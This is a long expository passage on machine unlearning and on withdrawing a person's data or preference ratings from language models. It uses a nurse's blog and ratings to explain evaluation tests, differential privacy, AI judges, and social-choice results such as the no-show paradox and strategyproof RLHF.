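The most direct test of an unlearning method compares the resulting model with one retrained without the person's data, but a developer that can retrain the model can simply use the retrained version. Researchers therefore work on a small scale. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions about invented authors, so a model can't learn the answers from its other training data. Researchers train one model on all the invented authors and another on only some of them, use an unlearning method to remove the remaining authors from the first, and compare the two.

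Yoon and colleagues point out that several later studies use TOFU without the comparison model and only count how often the unlearned model fails to give the original answer. On that measure, a model that refused every question about hospices would get a perfect score for forgetting the nurse's blog, even though a model retrained without the blog would still answer many of those questions from other sources.

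Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. In its simplest form, it checks whether the model gives the record an unusually high probability. Researchers measure success as the chance that the test ranks a deleted record above one the model never saw, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then compare the unlearned model with a retrained one:

leakage = (score for unlearned model − score for retrained model) / score for retrained model

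If the test's score is 0.60 on the unlearned model and 0.50 on the retrained one, leakage is 0.2. Negative leakage is also a bad sign, because it means the unlearned model handles the deleted records worse than a model that never saw them, which can reveal that someone removed them.

A third test trains the model on the deleted data again and measures how quickly it learns. A model that still holds traces of the data should relearn it faster. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) measures the model's error at each step of this retraining, subtracts the lowest error it could reach, and adds up the differences, so a larger total means slower relearning.

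Tran and Woo design their unlearning method to make this total as large as possible. That may be sensible for dangerous material, which should be hard to recover, but it is the wrong target for a deletion request. A model that learns the nurse's posts more slowly than a model that never saw them still differs from that model. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend comparing relearning with a retrained model. They also list studies in which supposedly removed material came back after researchers rephrased a question or gave the model a little harmless extra training.

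The nurse could hardly run any of these tests herself. Membership inference requires the probabilities a model assigns to a text, which most chatbots don't show, and the other two tests require training. Even complete access to the model might not settle whether it was trained on her posts. Bourtoule and colleagues note that models with different training data can end up with the same parameters, so the parameters can't prove that her posts were absent. X's system records the deletion request, the reduced dataset and each step of the replay. An auditor could check those records, but would have to trust that the developer hadn't altered them.

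### When similar texts remain

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested how well deletion works when a dataset also contains items similar to the deleted one. They trained small language models on questions and answers, each with many paraphrases, and then used eight approximate methods to remove only the originals. They tested the models on 50 paraphrases of each original. After seven of the eight methods, a Llama model with about one billion parameters still gave answers closer to the training answers than it had before it learned any of this material. The eighth method damaged the model's ability to answer at all. The paraphrases in the training data also made the originals harder to remove.

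More surprisingly, retraining from scratch also failed their test. They removed one image from a training set and trained a new classifier, but could still reconstruct a picture that closely resembled the removed image, because similar images remained in the set. The resemblance largely disappeared once they also removed five similar images. On a set of clothing pictures, removing these extra images lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.5 percent compared with removing the single image.

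Xu and colleagues conclude that unlearning an item should also remove the influence it shares with related items. Yoon and colleagues disagree, arguing that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give the same answer if the same information appears in data the developer may still use.

Yoon and colleagues have the better definition for a person who withholds her data. The nurse may ask a developer to act as if she had contributed nothing, but other nurses have written similar posts, and some of them may be glad to have their posts used. To remove everything that resembles her writing, the developer would have to delete those posts too. Xu and colleagues have a stronger case when the similar texts are copies of her own, such as a reader's repost of her blog. The developer should then look for the copies before claiming to have removed her work.

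### When the data is rare

Models tend to memorise rare examples more strongly, but most tests of unlearning delete examples at random and so seldom include rare ones. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, examined this problem using emails from the American company Enron, in which Houston's telephone area code appears 135,307 times and one Pennsylvania code appears once.

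They trained a model on a set of emails, unlearned some of them, and measured leakage by membership inference. Then they repeated the experiment with the same emails, changing only the area codes to the rarest one, so any difference in leakage had to come from how rare the code was. The table shows some of their results for GPT-2, a small older model. Langevin unlearning adds random noise during both training and unlearning. SCRUB pushes the model away from its original answers on the deleted data while keeping its answers on the remaining data close to the originals.

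| Method | Leakage, original emails | Leakage, rare area code | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 49% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 57% |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 50% |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.093 | 0.144 | 54% |

Wei and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on two models and three datasets, and in most cases leakage was at least 20 percent higher for rare data. Gradient ascent and Langevin unlearning cut leakage by about half both for people with rare numbers and for everyone else, but it remained about 50 percent higher for those with rare numbers. The study uses "minority" for anything uncommon in the data, which need not be a social group. It tested only fine-tuning, on models that are now old.

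In later work on images, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also found that the difficulty of unlearning varied greatly with the choice of images. Gradient ascent showed no sign of success in any run on the images with the most influence on the model. If this also holds for large language models, a person whose data is unusual can learn little from an average result about how well her own data can be removed, and she may have the strongest reason to ask for deletion.

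### What deletion does to a model's values

Suppose a model's lean for or against continuing a dying parent's treatment matches the share of training texts on each side. Of 5,000 texts, 3,000 favour comfort care, and the nurse wrote one of them. Exact deletion of her text changes the share from 60 percent to 2,999/4,999, or 59.992 percent. The developer has done everything she asked, but users won't notice a difference, because 2,999 other people expressed the same view.

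The result is different if few people have written about a subject. Suppose only three texts discuss hospice care in a small religious community, and the nurse and one other writer agree. Deleting her text reduces the share of texts expressing their view from two-thirds to one-half. Deletion would therefore affect a model's values most where few others share the person's view or write about the subject. Results from Wei and colleagues suggest that approximate methods may be least reliable for this kind of text, although they studied telephone numbers and similar details rather than opinions.

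Real models do more than count texts, and a text's influence on their values can extend to subjects it never mentioned. Yoon and colleagues call such effects derived capabilities. They give the example of a developer that trains a model, without permission, on another model's solutions to mathematical problems. If the model gets better at mathematics in general, blocking those solutions doesn't undo the benefit. A faithful deletion would also remove the improvement, unless a model retrained without the solutions had it too.

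By the same reasoning, researchers should test for the nurse's influence by comparing an unlearned model's answers with a retrained model's, rather than by checking whether a model can quote her blog. They should use many questions that call for a stance, as Bhatia and colleagues did in *Value Drifts*. In the first example, though, they would be looking for a change of 0.008 percentage points. Chance differences between training runs would almost certainly be larger, so even the developer couldn't confirm that her influence on the model's values was gone.

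Deletion also affects only the model to which the developer applies it. If that model has already been used to write training material for another, the second may have inherited its leanings, as Liu and colleagues' student models did. Unlearning the nurse's posts in the first model does not change the second. Withdrawn ratings create a similar problem, because a reward model may already have passed on what it learned from them.

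### Whether developers offer it

As of late 2026, none of the six large chatbots compared earlier has a training setting that removes a person's data from a finished model. Even Anthropic's setting applies only to future training. It is unclear whether any large developer would unlearn a person's data if she asked directly. Exact unlearning methods require the developer to prepare before training, and approximate methods can't yet reliably guarantee removal.

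Successfully deleting a person's data from a model might not keep it out of the chatbot's answers. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a review of research up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that current systems also draw on search indexes, stored memories and other tools. Even if a developer removed the nurse's posts from the model completely, the chatbot could still find her blog on the web and summarise it.

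She can more realistically hope that the developer will block a few private details now and leave her posts out of the next model. Leaving them out prevents them from influencing that model only if the developer trains it from scratch and doesn't train it on the old model's output. If the developer continues training the old model instead, the new one starts with parameters that her posts helped set.

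## Withdrawing ratings from preference training

The nurse's ratings record her values more directly than her blog does. Suppose she compared 300 pairs of answers for a data platform and now wants the developer to stop using her judgments. Each judgment is a row in a table, so deleting them takes seconds, but the developer may already have trained several models on them, one after another.

### From the ratings table to later models

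*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies exact unlearning to systems that keep learning from their users, and replaces the deleted data with a fixed placeholder. The nurse's withdrawal would be complete only if it covered every model that learned from her choices, directly or through another model.

| Stage | How her choices get in | What the developer has to redo | Records it needs |
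|---|---|---|---|
| Stored comparisons | She made them | Delete her 300 rows and any copies | A rater code on every row |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The examples may include answers that raters preferred | Fine-tune again without the answers she selected | The source of each example |
| Reward model | It learns to predict raters' choices | Train it again on the remaining rows | The exact dataset and settings |
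| Main model | The reward model scores its answers | Repeat the reinforcement learning with the new reward model | A copy of the model from before that training |
| Later models | They learn from the main model's output | Generate that material again and retrain | Which model wrote each text |

Retraining only the reward model would change nothing for users, because a finished chatbot normally answers without using it. Direct preference optimisation trains the main model directly on the ratings. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this step usually follows supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. The ratings therefore also influence the model through that fine-tuning.

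Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a model retains traces of individual choices, using a simple attack that guesses which of two answers a rater preferred. After ordinary direct preference optimisation, the attack's accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points more on comparisons from the training data than on new ones. The model had therefore partly memorised the raters' choices, as well as learning what people generally like.

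The nurse's ratings can also influence other people's. Developers may collect ratings in rounds, with each new model writing the answers for the next round. If she took part in the first round, everyone in the second compared answers that her ratings had slightly shaped. Removing her influence completely would mean discarding their ratings too, which few developers would accept.

### What one withdrawal changes

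Suppose 100 raters each made 300 comparisons between the same two kinds of answer to questions about a dying relative. Answer A asks what the patient wanted, and answer B goes straight to medical advice. Of the 30,000 comparisons, 18,000 favour B, so the gap between the scores is

ln(18,000/12,000) = 0.405

The nurse chose A all 300 times. If the developer retrains the reward model without her, the gap becomes

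ln(18,000/11,700) = 0.431

The reward model is now what it would have been if she had never rated, so the withdrawal is real. The model also fits her preferences slightly less well, because the predicted chance that a rater prefers A falls from 40 to 39.4 percent. Reinforcement learning can magnify the difference. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier, the odds of the chatbot giving B rather than A rise from about 58:1 to about 74:1, so it would give A in about 13 of every 1,000 replies instead of 17.

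If she had chosen B 180 times and A 120 times, the same proportion as the raters as a whole, the gap would have stayed at 0.405. She would have achieved non-use without changing the scores.

One person's withdrawal has more effect on a small panel. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many preference judgments come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes within the developer's own organisation. If ten raters made 3,000 comparisons each and one who always chose A withdrew, the gap would rise from 0.405 to ln(18,000/9,000), or 0.693.

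Removing a selected group from real data can also have a large effect. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent from two datasets. The majority's judgment of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. These annotators didn't ask to leave, and the researchers doubt that the removed answers expressed real preferences, so people who choose to withdraw might have a different effect. Still, the result shows that an average across thousands of comparisons can stay stable while the answers to many particular questions change.

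### The records that make withdrawal possible

The developer can't remove the nurse's ratings unless it knows which ones are hers. Few public datasets include this information. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses one that does, MultiPref, which has 30,847 usable judgments from 227 identified annotators. Without identifiers, a rater who wants to withdraw would have to recognise her own choices among thousands of others. A developer that has already shared the dataset would also need a list of recipients so that it could ask them to delete the same rows.

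The same identifiers let a developer study its raters. Ferrara and colleagues add one number for each annotator to the usual formula:

P(annotator k prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂ + θₖ(g₁ − g₂))

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), r₁ and r₂ are the scores, and g is 1 if an answer has some attribute, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't. The number θₖ represents how strongly annotator k favours that attribute regardless of quality. Estimating θₖ helps keep this bias out of the model. On MultiPref, the method removed about half of the extra length that ordinary training produced.

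This is a good use of identifiers, but it also produces a profile of each rater. In another experiment, Ferrara and colleagues simulated annotators who favoured answers signed with names that suggested a particular gender or race. Applied to real people, the method could let a developer estimate each worker's prejudice. Jiang and colleagues warn that choices on political or ethical questions can reveal a person's beliefs or group membership, and could lead to harassment or discrimination at work.

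A rater identifier is personal data if someone can connect it with the rater. A developer that deletes the identifiers protects her privacy but can no longer honour a withdrawal. As a compromise, the data platform could keep the names and give the developer only random codes. The nurse could then quote her code when she withdraws. The code would still link her 300 choices to one another, so someone who recognised a few as hers could learn the rest.

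A paid rater may also have a weaker legal right to withdraw than a blogger, because she can't object under Article 21 of the GDPR if the developer relies on its contract with her to process her data.

### Unlearning the reward model first

Repeating the reinforcement learning is expensive, so a developer might prefer to adjust the models it already has. It can't directly unlearn a rating from the main model, because a rating compares two answers and the main model produces only one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, December 2025) therefore proposes a two-phase method.

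They start from a trained model's unsatisfactory answers and look for the comparisons that probably caused each one. To do this, they use the reward model's internal representations of the texts. They select nearby comparisons whose representations, mixed in the right proportions, come as close as possible to that of the bad answer.

Phase one uses gradient ascent to make the reward model less likely to predict the recorded choices in those comparisons. Phase two trains the main model with the altered reward model, but only on the prompts that had received bad answers. A penalty keeps the main model's answers to the other prompts close to what they were.

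Liu and colleagues tested the method on dialogue and summarisation, using models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. It preferred the trained model's answers in 67 to 71 percent of comparisons when the training was ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding the two phases raised that share by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

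That is good evidence that the method improves answers, but it doesn't show that the selected ratings have lost their influence. The main tests compare the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, not with a model retrained without those ratings. One reason Liu and colleagues give for not retraining is that it would eliminate the ratings' influence on the whole model, even where that influence is useful, but the nurse is asking for it to be eliminated everywhere.

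A developer could adapt the method by applying phase one to her 300 ratings and phase two to every prompt, without the penalty that preserves old answers. It would still have to know when to stop. In the worked example, the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to her choices is

−300 · ln(1 + exp(d))

where d is the score gap. Gradient ascent lowers this value by widening the gap, and the right place to stop is 0.431. If the developer continues to 0.6, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A falls to 35 percent, well below the 39.4 percent it would be if the nurse had never taken part. In this simple case the developer can calculate the target, but with a real reward model it would have to retrain to find it.

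Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, also use unlearning to make a model behave better. They estimate how much removing each undesirable example would help, then choose which examples to unlearn and how strongly. On Llama 2, removing a single example had so little effect that they compared groups of 32. Removing some groups worsened the model's alignment, so their method can leave an example in by giving it a weight of zero.

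A developer honouring a withdrawal can't choose in this way. It has to remove the nurse's ratings even if they were the most useful in the dataset. Removing them fully may make the model worse, so a better model afterwards doesn't show that the deletion worked.

### Limiting each rater's influence in advance

Differential privacy avoids the need to trace ratings through a series of models, because the developer limits everyone's influence before training. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define it for a whole person rather than a single rating. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's contributions. For every set S of possible results,

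Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

With ε at 1 and δ at 0, one person's ratings can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, or 2.72. Suppose training without the nurse's ratings has a 10 percent chance of producing a model that leans towards comfort care. With her ratings, the chance must be between 3.7 and 27 percent. For ten people together the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee no longer protects them as a group.

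*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) adds privacy only when training the reward model. The guarantee also covers anything a developer then does with that model, as long as the developer doesn't use the ratings again. If a developer uses the reward model to train a chatbot, and the chatbot writes text for training another model, the limit on the nurse's influence still holds. No deletion method described so far can do this without redoing the later stages.

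#### One rating or one person

Most methods protect a single rating, which is much easier than protecting all of a person's ratings. In randomised response, software sometimes reverses a rater's choice before the developer sees it. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the probability of keeping the true choice as e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73 percent when ε is 1. The developer can't be sure what a rater chose in any one comparison, but it knows how often the software reverses choices and can correct for this in a large dataset.

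But the nurse made 300 choices. If each has an ε of 1, the limit for all her choices together is e^300, roughly a 1 followed by 130 zeros, which is too large to protect her. Zhang and colleagues explain that the developer would have to divide ε by the number of ratings. To give her a total ε of 1, each choice would get an ε of 1/300, and the software would keep her true choice only 50.08 percent of the time.

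The developer could then learn almost nothing from the 100 raters, even though 18,000 of their 30,000 actual choices favoured B. On average, 15,005 of the recorded choices would favour B, only five more than half, and chance typically moves the total by about 87.

Zhang and colleagues propose a better method that averages the adjustments suggested by each person's ratings, discards outliers, and adds noise to the result. If every rater supplies 100 times as many ratings, the upper bound on this method's error becomes ten times smaller, whereas the bound for randomised response becomes about ten times larger. In tests on summarising and on writing text with a particular sentiment, it outperformed other person-level methods. However, the developer still needs identifiers during training to tell which ratings belong to the same person.

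#### What privacy costs in accuracy

Recent experiments use comparisons kept out of training to measure how often a model gives the higher score to the answer a person preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. The results below all use Anthropic's public dataset of choices about helpful and harmless answers.

| Method and model | What it protects | ε | Accuracy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
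| Jiang and colleagues' method, Qwen2.5-3B | One choice | 1 | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method, Qwen2.5-3B | One choice | 0.5 | 59.4% | 64.8% |
| Standard noisy training, Qwen2.5-3B | One choice and its texts | 16 | 55% | 64% |
| Cho and Sun's method, Gemma-2B | One choice and its texts | 1 | 59.4% | Not compared |
| Noisy direct preference optimisation, Gemma-2B | One choice and its texts | 1 | 51.9% | Not compared |

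Jiang and colleagues get good results partly because they protect only the choice between two answers, treating the prompt and the answers themselves as public. Reversing a choice changes the model's adjustment along a single line, so they add randomness only along that line. Standard noisy training adds randomness in every direction, of which a large model has billions, and it took six times as long as ordinary training.

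At an ε of 1, their method scores 1.2 percentage points lower than ordinary training. At 0.5 it scores 5.4 points lower, which erases more than a third of ordinary training's 14.8-point advantage over guessing. The private versions almost eliminated the memorisation that the attack had revealed.

Cho and Sun also protect the texts, because a user's prompt may describe something private, such as an illness. They leave most of the model unchanged and train only a small final layer to produce scores, which makes the noise less damaging. They used 32,000 training pairs for their comparisons and measured accuracy slightly differently for different methods, so the gap between 59.4 and 51.9 percent is only a rough guide.

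None of the results in the table protects a person who supplied 300 ratings. Jiang and colleagues name person-level protection as future work.

#### A voice too small to matter

An ε of 1 still allows a person considerable influence, as the range from 3.7 to 27 percent shows. The developer would need a much smaller ε to make the nurse's influence negligible. At 0.01, her ratings could move a 10 percent chance only to between 9.9 and 10.1 percent. This would remove nearly all her influence without her having to ask, but it would also remove nearly all the influence of every rater who wants to be heard.

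On a small panel, the raters would have little influence even if they all agreed. If 100 people each have an ε of 0.01, all of them together can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.72, the same as one rater could at an ε of 1. With a million raters, the same limit on each person would still leave the group plenty of influence.

Even then, the limit has the greatest effect on people with unusual knowledge. Suppose the nurse is the only rater who has worked with families from a small religious community. With ordinary training, a model might learn a lot from her about their wishes, but a strict limit prevents this. Cho and Sun use a similar case to prove that any private method must lose some accuracy. They imagine two situations that differ only in which answer is better for one rare kind of prompt. A private method can't respond strongly to the few ratings that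 would show which answer is better. It also can't make an exception for raters who would gladly give up their privacy to be heard, unless the developer sets their limits separately.

### When a model does the rating

Developers can also have a model choose between answers in place of a person. *SpecAlign* (2026) attributes the growth of such methods to the demand for preference data, while *Reflections and New Directions* attributes it to the limits of human annotation labour. In Constitutional AI, an early example, a model judges its own answers against principles that people wrote, then revises the answers.

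*Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares human and machine-made preference data, shows how few people are needed to produce it. For the machine-made data, a model based on Llama 3.1 writes the answers and Qwen-3-32B picks the better of each pair. People's choices still have an indirect influence, because the researchers modelled the structure of their helpfulness dataset on Anthropic's human preference dataset.

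No row in such a dataset has the nurse's code on it, so she has nothing to withdraw. She may still have influenced the labels if the judging model learned from her blog or her earlier ratings. To remove that influence, the developer would have to retrain the judging model, have it label every pair again, and then repeat the training that used those labels. If another company made the judging model, the developer probably can't find out whether her data was in it.

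An AI judge can also erase the small effect that a withdrawal would otherwise have. Suppose the developer trains a judge on the 30,000 comparisons and has it always pick the answer that more raters would prefer. It picks B every time, so a 60 percent majority for B becomes 100 percent of the new labels. If the developer removes the nurse's 300 ratings and retrains the judge, it still picks B every time, so the new labels are the same with or without her ratings.

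How well a judge represents people depends partly on which comparisons the developer keeps. *PADMÉ* (2026), which builds data for testing programs that evaluate AI agents, compares machine-made labels with the majority vote of three people. The two matched 73.3 percent of the time before filtering and 84.6 percent afterwards. Agreement among the three people also rose, from 0.47 to 0.69 on a standard measure, so filtering seems to have removed many cases on which they disagreed. In a test of agents, some of those cases may simply have been unclear, but in a dataset about values, they would include the questions on which a minority most needs its own raters.

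AI ratings help people who would rather not take part, because a developer that needs fewer human ratings has less reason to collect theirs. But the choice of values depends more on the people who select the AI judge and write its instructions. If the nurse objects to how it rates answers about dying patients, she would have to persuade those people to change it.

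## Combining preferences when some people abstain

A developer that lets raters withdraw still has to combine the remaining ratings into one target for the model. Depending on the method, withdrawing could get people a better outcome, which would give them a reason to withhold their preferences, or it may move the outcome away from what they wanted. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision, has precise results about who gains by abstaining. Survey statistics has methods for estimating what absent people would have said.

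### An election that punishes a voter for turning up

Suppose a developer asks seven people to rank three kinds of answer to a question about a dying parent. In answer A, the AI asks what the parent wanted. In B, it goes straight to medical advice, and in C, it refers the family to a hospice team. Four people rank the answers A, B, C, and the other three rank them B, C, A.

The developer uses Black's rule. If one answer beats each of the others head to head, it wins. Otherwise, an answer gets two points for each ranking that places it first, one for each that places it second and none for each that places it last, and the answer with the most points wins. Here A beats both B and C by 4 to 3, so A wins.

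Now the nurse joins and ranks the answers C, A, B. A still beats B, by 5 to 3, but A now ties with C at 4 votes each. No answer beats both of the others any more, so the developer counts points, and B wins with 10 to A's 9 and C's 5. By voting honestly, the nurse has changed the winner from her second choice to her last.

Social choice theorists call it the no-show paradox when a voter gets a better result by staying away than by voting honestly. A voting rule has the participation property if this can never happen. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) write f(R) for the winner when everyone votes and f(R − i) for the winner without voter i. Participation requires that every voter i likes f(R) at least as much as f(R − i), whatever rankings people submit.

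The Borda count, which counts points from the start, always has this property. If X wins without the nurse's vote and Y wins with it, her ballot must have given Y more points than X, so she must prefer Y. In the example, B would have won on points with or without her.

A public consultation might instead choose a set of principles, with each person approving the ones they like. In *Participation Incentives in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, Bullinger, Dong and colleagues (2023) prove that here too, voters can't gain by abstaining under rules based on adding up scores, even if a whole group abstains together. Under most rules that pick the winners one at a time, abstaining can help. With some of these rules, a voter may approve of only one winner if she votes, but all except one if she abstains. She would struggle to exploit this, because working out whether abstaining helps is computationally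 hard.

### Moulin's theorem

Black's rule is a Condorcet rule, meaning that it picks the answer that beats every other answer head to head whenever there is one. Many theorists consider this essential to majority rule. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that no Condorcet rule has the participation property once there are at least four possible answers and 25 voters.

Brandt and colleagues lowered the number of voters to 12. They wrote the two requirements as a logical formula and had a program search for a rule that satisfied both. The program found one for four alternatives and up to 11 voters, which showed that the number can't go below 12.

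With only three answers, some Condorcet rules are safe. One is maximin, which picks the answer whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. In the election above, it picks A whether or not the nurse votes.

Adding a fourth answer, D, means that maximin can leave a voter worse off than if she had abstained. Suppose B does worst against A, and C does worst against D. A voter who ranks them A, B, C, D makes B's worst result worse by preferring A to B, and improves C's worst result by preferring C to D. Her vote can therefore move C ahead of B, even though she prefers B.

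Mohsin (2026) shows in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* that the no-show paradox cannot happen under a Condorcet rule if opinions lie along a single line. Suppose the answers run from "always continue treatment" to "always stop", and people prefer answers closer to their own position. Some answer then beats or ties with every other. If that answer is A, and some people who prefer B leave, A's lead over B only grows, so they cannot make B win by leaving. Views about dying also involve honesty, religious duty and the family's wishes, so they may not fit on one line.

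The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to those voters' next choices. Mohsin finds this rule highly vulnerable even when opinions lie along a single line, especially to abstention by people at the two ends.

### How reward learning counts ratings

Raters don't submit ballots, but a reward model combines their choices much as a voting rule would. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard reward learning ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count. They define an answer's Borda score as the average chance that a rater prefers it to another answer:

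BC(a) = average over all b of P(a preferred to b)

The learned scores then satisfy r_a > r_b exactly when BC(a) > BC(b).

The proof rests on what training does to each score. Leaving aside a small penalty that keeps the scores finite, training settles where each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

Σ_b 1/(1 + exp(r_b − r_a)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

The left side increases with r_a, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score. With only two answers, a 60 percent majority again gives a gap of 0.405.

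A Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, and it can reject the majority's favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five put blue first. Without green on the list, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. A developer can therefore change the winner by changing which answers it includes.

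If the theorem's conditions hold, a rater cannot get a top-ranked answer she likes better by withdrawing her honest ratings. The earlier example of 100 raters fits this, since withdrawing the nurse's 300 choices of A widened B's lead. However, the theorem covers only the order of the answers, and a chatbot's chance of giving each one also depends on the gaps between their scores.

### When a rater can gain by leaving

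Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can assign any score to any answer. Real preference data is much patchier. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voters usually rank every candidate, while each rater sees only a small part of a practically endless set of answers. They add that nothing guarantees which raters will judge which answers.

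The no-show paradox can return when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose raters compare A with B and C with B, but never A with C. The other raters split 10 to 10 between A and B, and prefer C to B by 12 to 10. With B's score set at zero, A scores ln(10/10) = 0 and C scores ln(12/10) = 0.182, so C ranks first.

The nurse still ranks the answers C, A, B. The developer happens to show her A and B five times, and C and B once. She answers honestly, which raises A's score to ln(15/10) = 0.405 but C's only to ln(13/10) = 0.262. A now ranks first, so she would have done better to abstain. Showing every rater every pair equally often would prevent this, but nobody can do that with thousands of possible answers.

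Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a more extreme case. Three equally large groups have preferences that together form a cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. If the dataset contains no comparisons of A with C, reward learning puts A first. If the comparisons of A with B are missing instead, it puts B first. The winner depends only on which pair the developer left out, since the groups' preferences are the same in both cases.

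*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains that a reward model which scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. The model can't adjust one score separately because all scores depend on the same weights, which training sets for the best overall fit. An honest choice might backfire in a similar way. If the nurse picks a long answer because it is kind, the model may learn to favour length, even on questions where she would want a short reply.

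Some developers also replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that reward learning then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. This makes the result respect majorities. But Copeland is a Condorcet rule, so Moulin's theorem applies, and honest raters are no longer assured that they can't lose by taking part.

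Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores and trains a model towards a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. Social choice theorists call this mix a maximal lottery. If one answer beats all the others, the mix contains only that answer. In the three-way cycle, the model would give each answer a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend this approach because it respects majorities without picking an arbitrary winner from a cycle.

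Whether a random rule has the participation property depends on what counts as gaining by abstaining. One version rules out only cases where abstaining would give a voter a better mix no matter how strongly she feels about each answer. Maximal lotteries satisfy this version. A stricter version requires that voting always give her a mix at least as good as abstaining would, no matter how strongly she feels. Brandt and colleagues show that no Condorcet rule can guarantee this with 12 or more voters and at least four answers.

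| Ideal version of the method | What comes out on top | Always picks an answer that beats all others? | Can an honest rater gain by staying away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning, all pairs compared equally | The answer with the highest average win rate | No | No |
| Reward learning, uneven pairs | It depends on the pairs | No | Yes |
| Majority choice for each pair, then reward learning | The answer with the most head-to-head wins | Yes | Yes, in some cases |
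| Nash learning | A mix that no other mix beats | Yes | Not clearly, but voting may not be clearly better either |

The paradox is probably a weak reason to choose one of these methods over another. To tell that she should abstain, a rater would need to know what everyone else had chosen and which pairs they had seen. The paradox matters more as a warning to developers that promise people their ratings will help them, because that promise can be false when the pairs are uneven.

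### Staying away and lying

Even under a rule where people can't get a better result by abstaining, they can sometimes get one by misreporting their preferences. In the colour example, suppose two of the three people who prefer blue falsely put red last. Red drops from 7 points to 5, and blue wins with 6. If they abstain instead, red wins 5 to 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters may have a reason to misreport their preferences, because reward learning shares this weakness with the Borda count.

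Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. They show that two recent methods for combining diverse preferences fail this test, and that under one of them a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. She gains far more influence than the others by pretending to care intensely about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody, including her.

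Complete protection against strategic misreporting sacrifices too much satisfaction. With k raters, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must in effect either let one fixed person decide or always choose between the same two options, and both kinds of rule can be terrible for nearly everyone.

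Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose five raters value gentleness at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average and the median are both 3. If the last rater claims to value it at 50, the average rises to 12, while the median stays at 3. Under some further assumptions about the data and the available models, the method approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

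Dai and Fleisig consider strategic behaviour less worrying when there are very many possible answers and the outcome is a set of scores. They are probably right about paid raters, who seldom know what others have chosen and have little to gain. It is easier to imagine people organising to rate a public chatbot's replies dishonestly.

A median doesn't protect against missing raters, however. If the rater who values gentleness at 5 leaves, the median of the remaining four falls to 2.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population whose preferences the model should follow. Withdrawals can make that assumption false even when everyone who stays is honest.

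### When the reason for leaving is the preference itself

Suppose 100 people, in two groups of 50, compare answers A and B. The groups might be people who have cared for a dying relative and people who have not. In the first group 45 prefer B, and in the second 15 do, so 60 percent of people prefer B. Then 25 of B's supporters in the first group withdraw.

| | First group, B to A | Second group, B to A | B's share |
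|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes part | 45 to 5 | 15 to 35 | 60% |
| 25 supporters of B leave | 20 to 5 | 15 to 35 | 46.7% |
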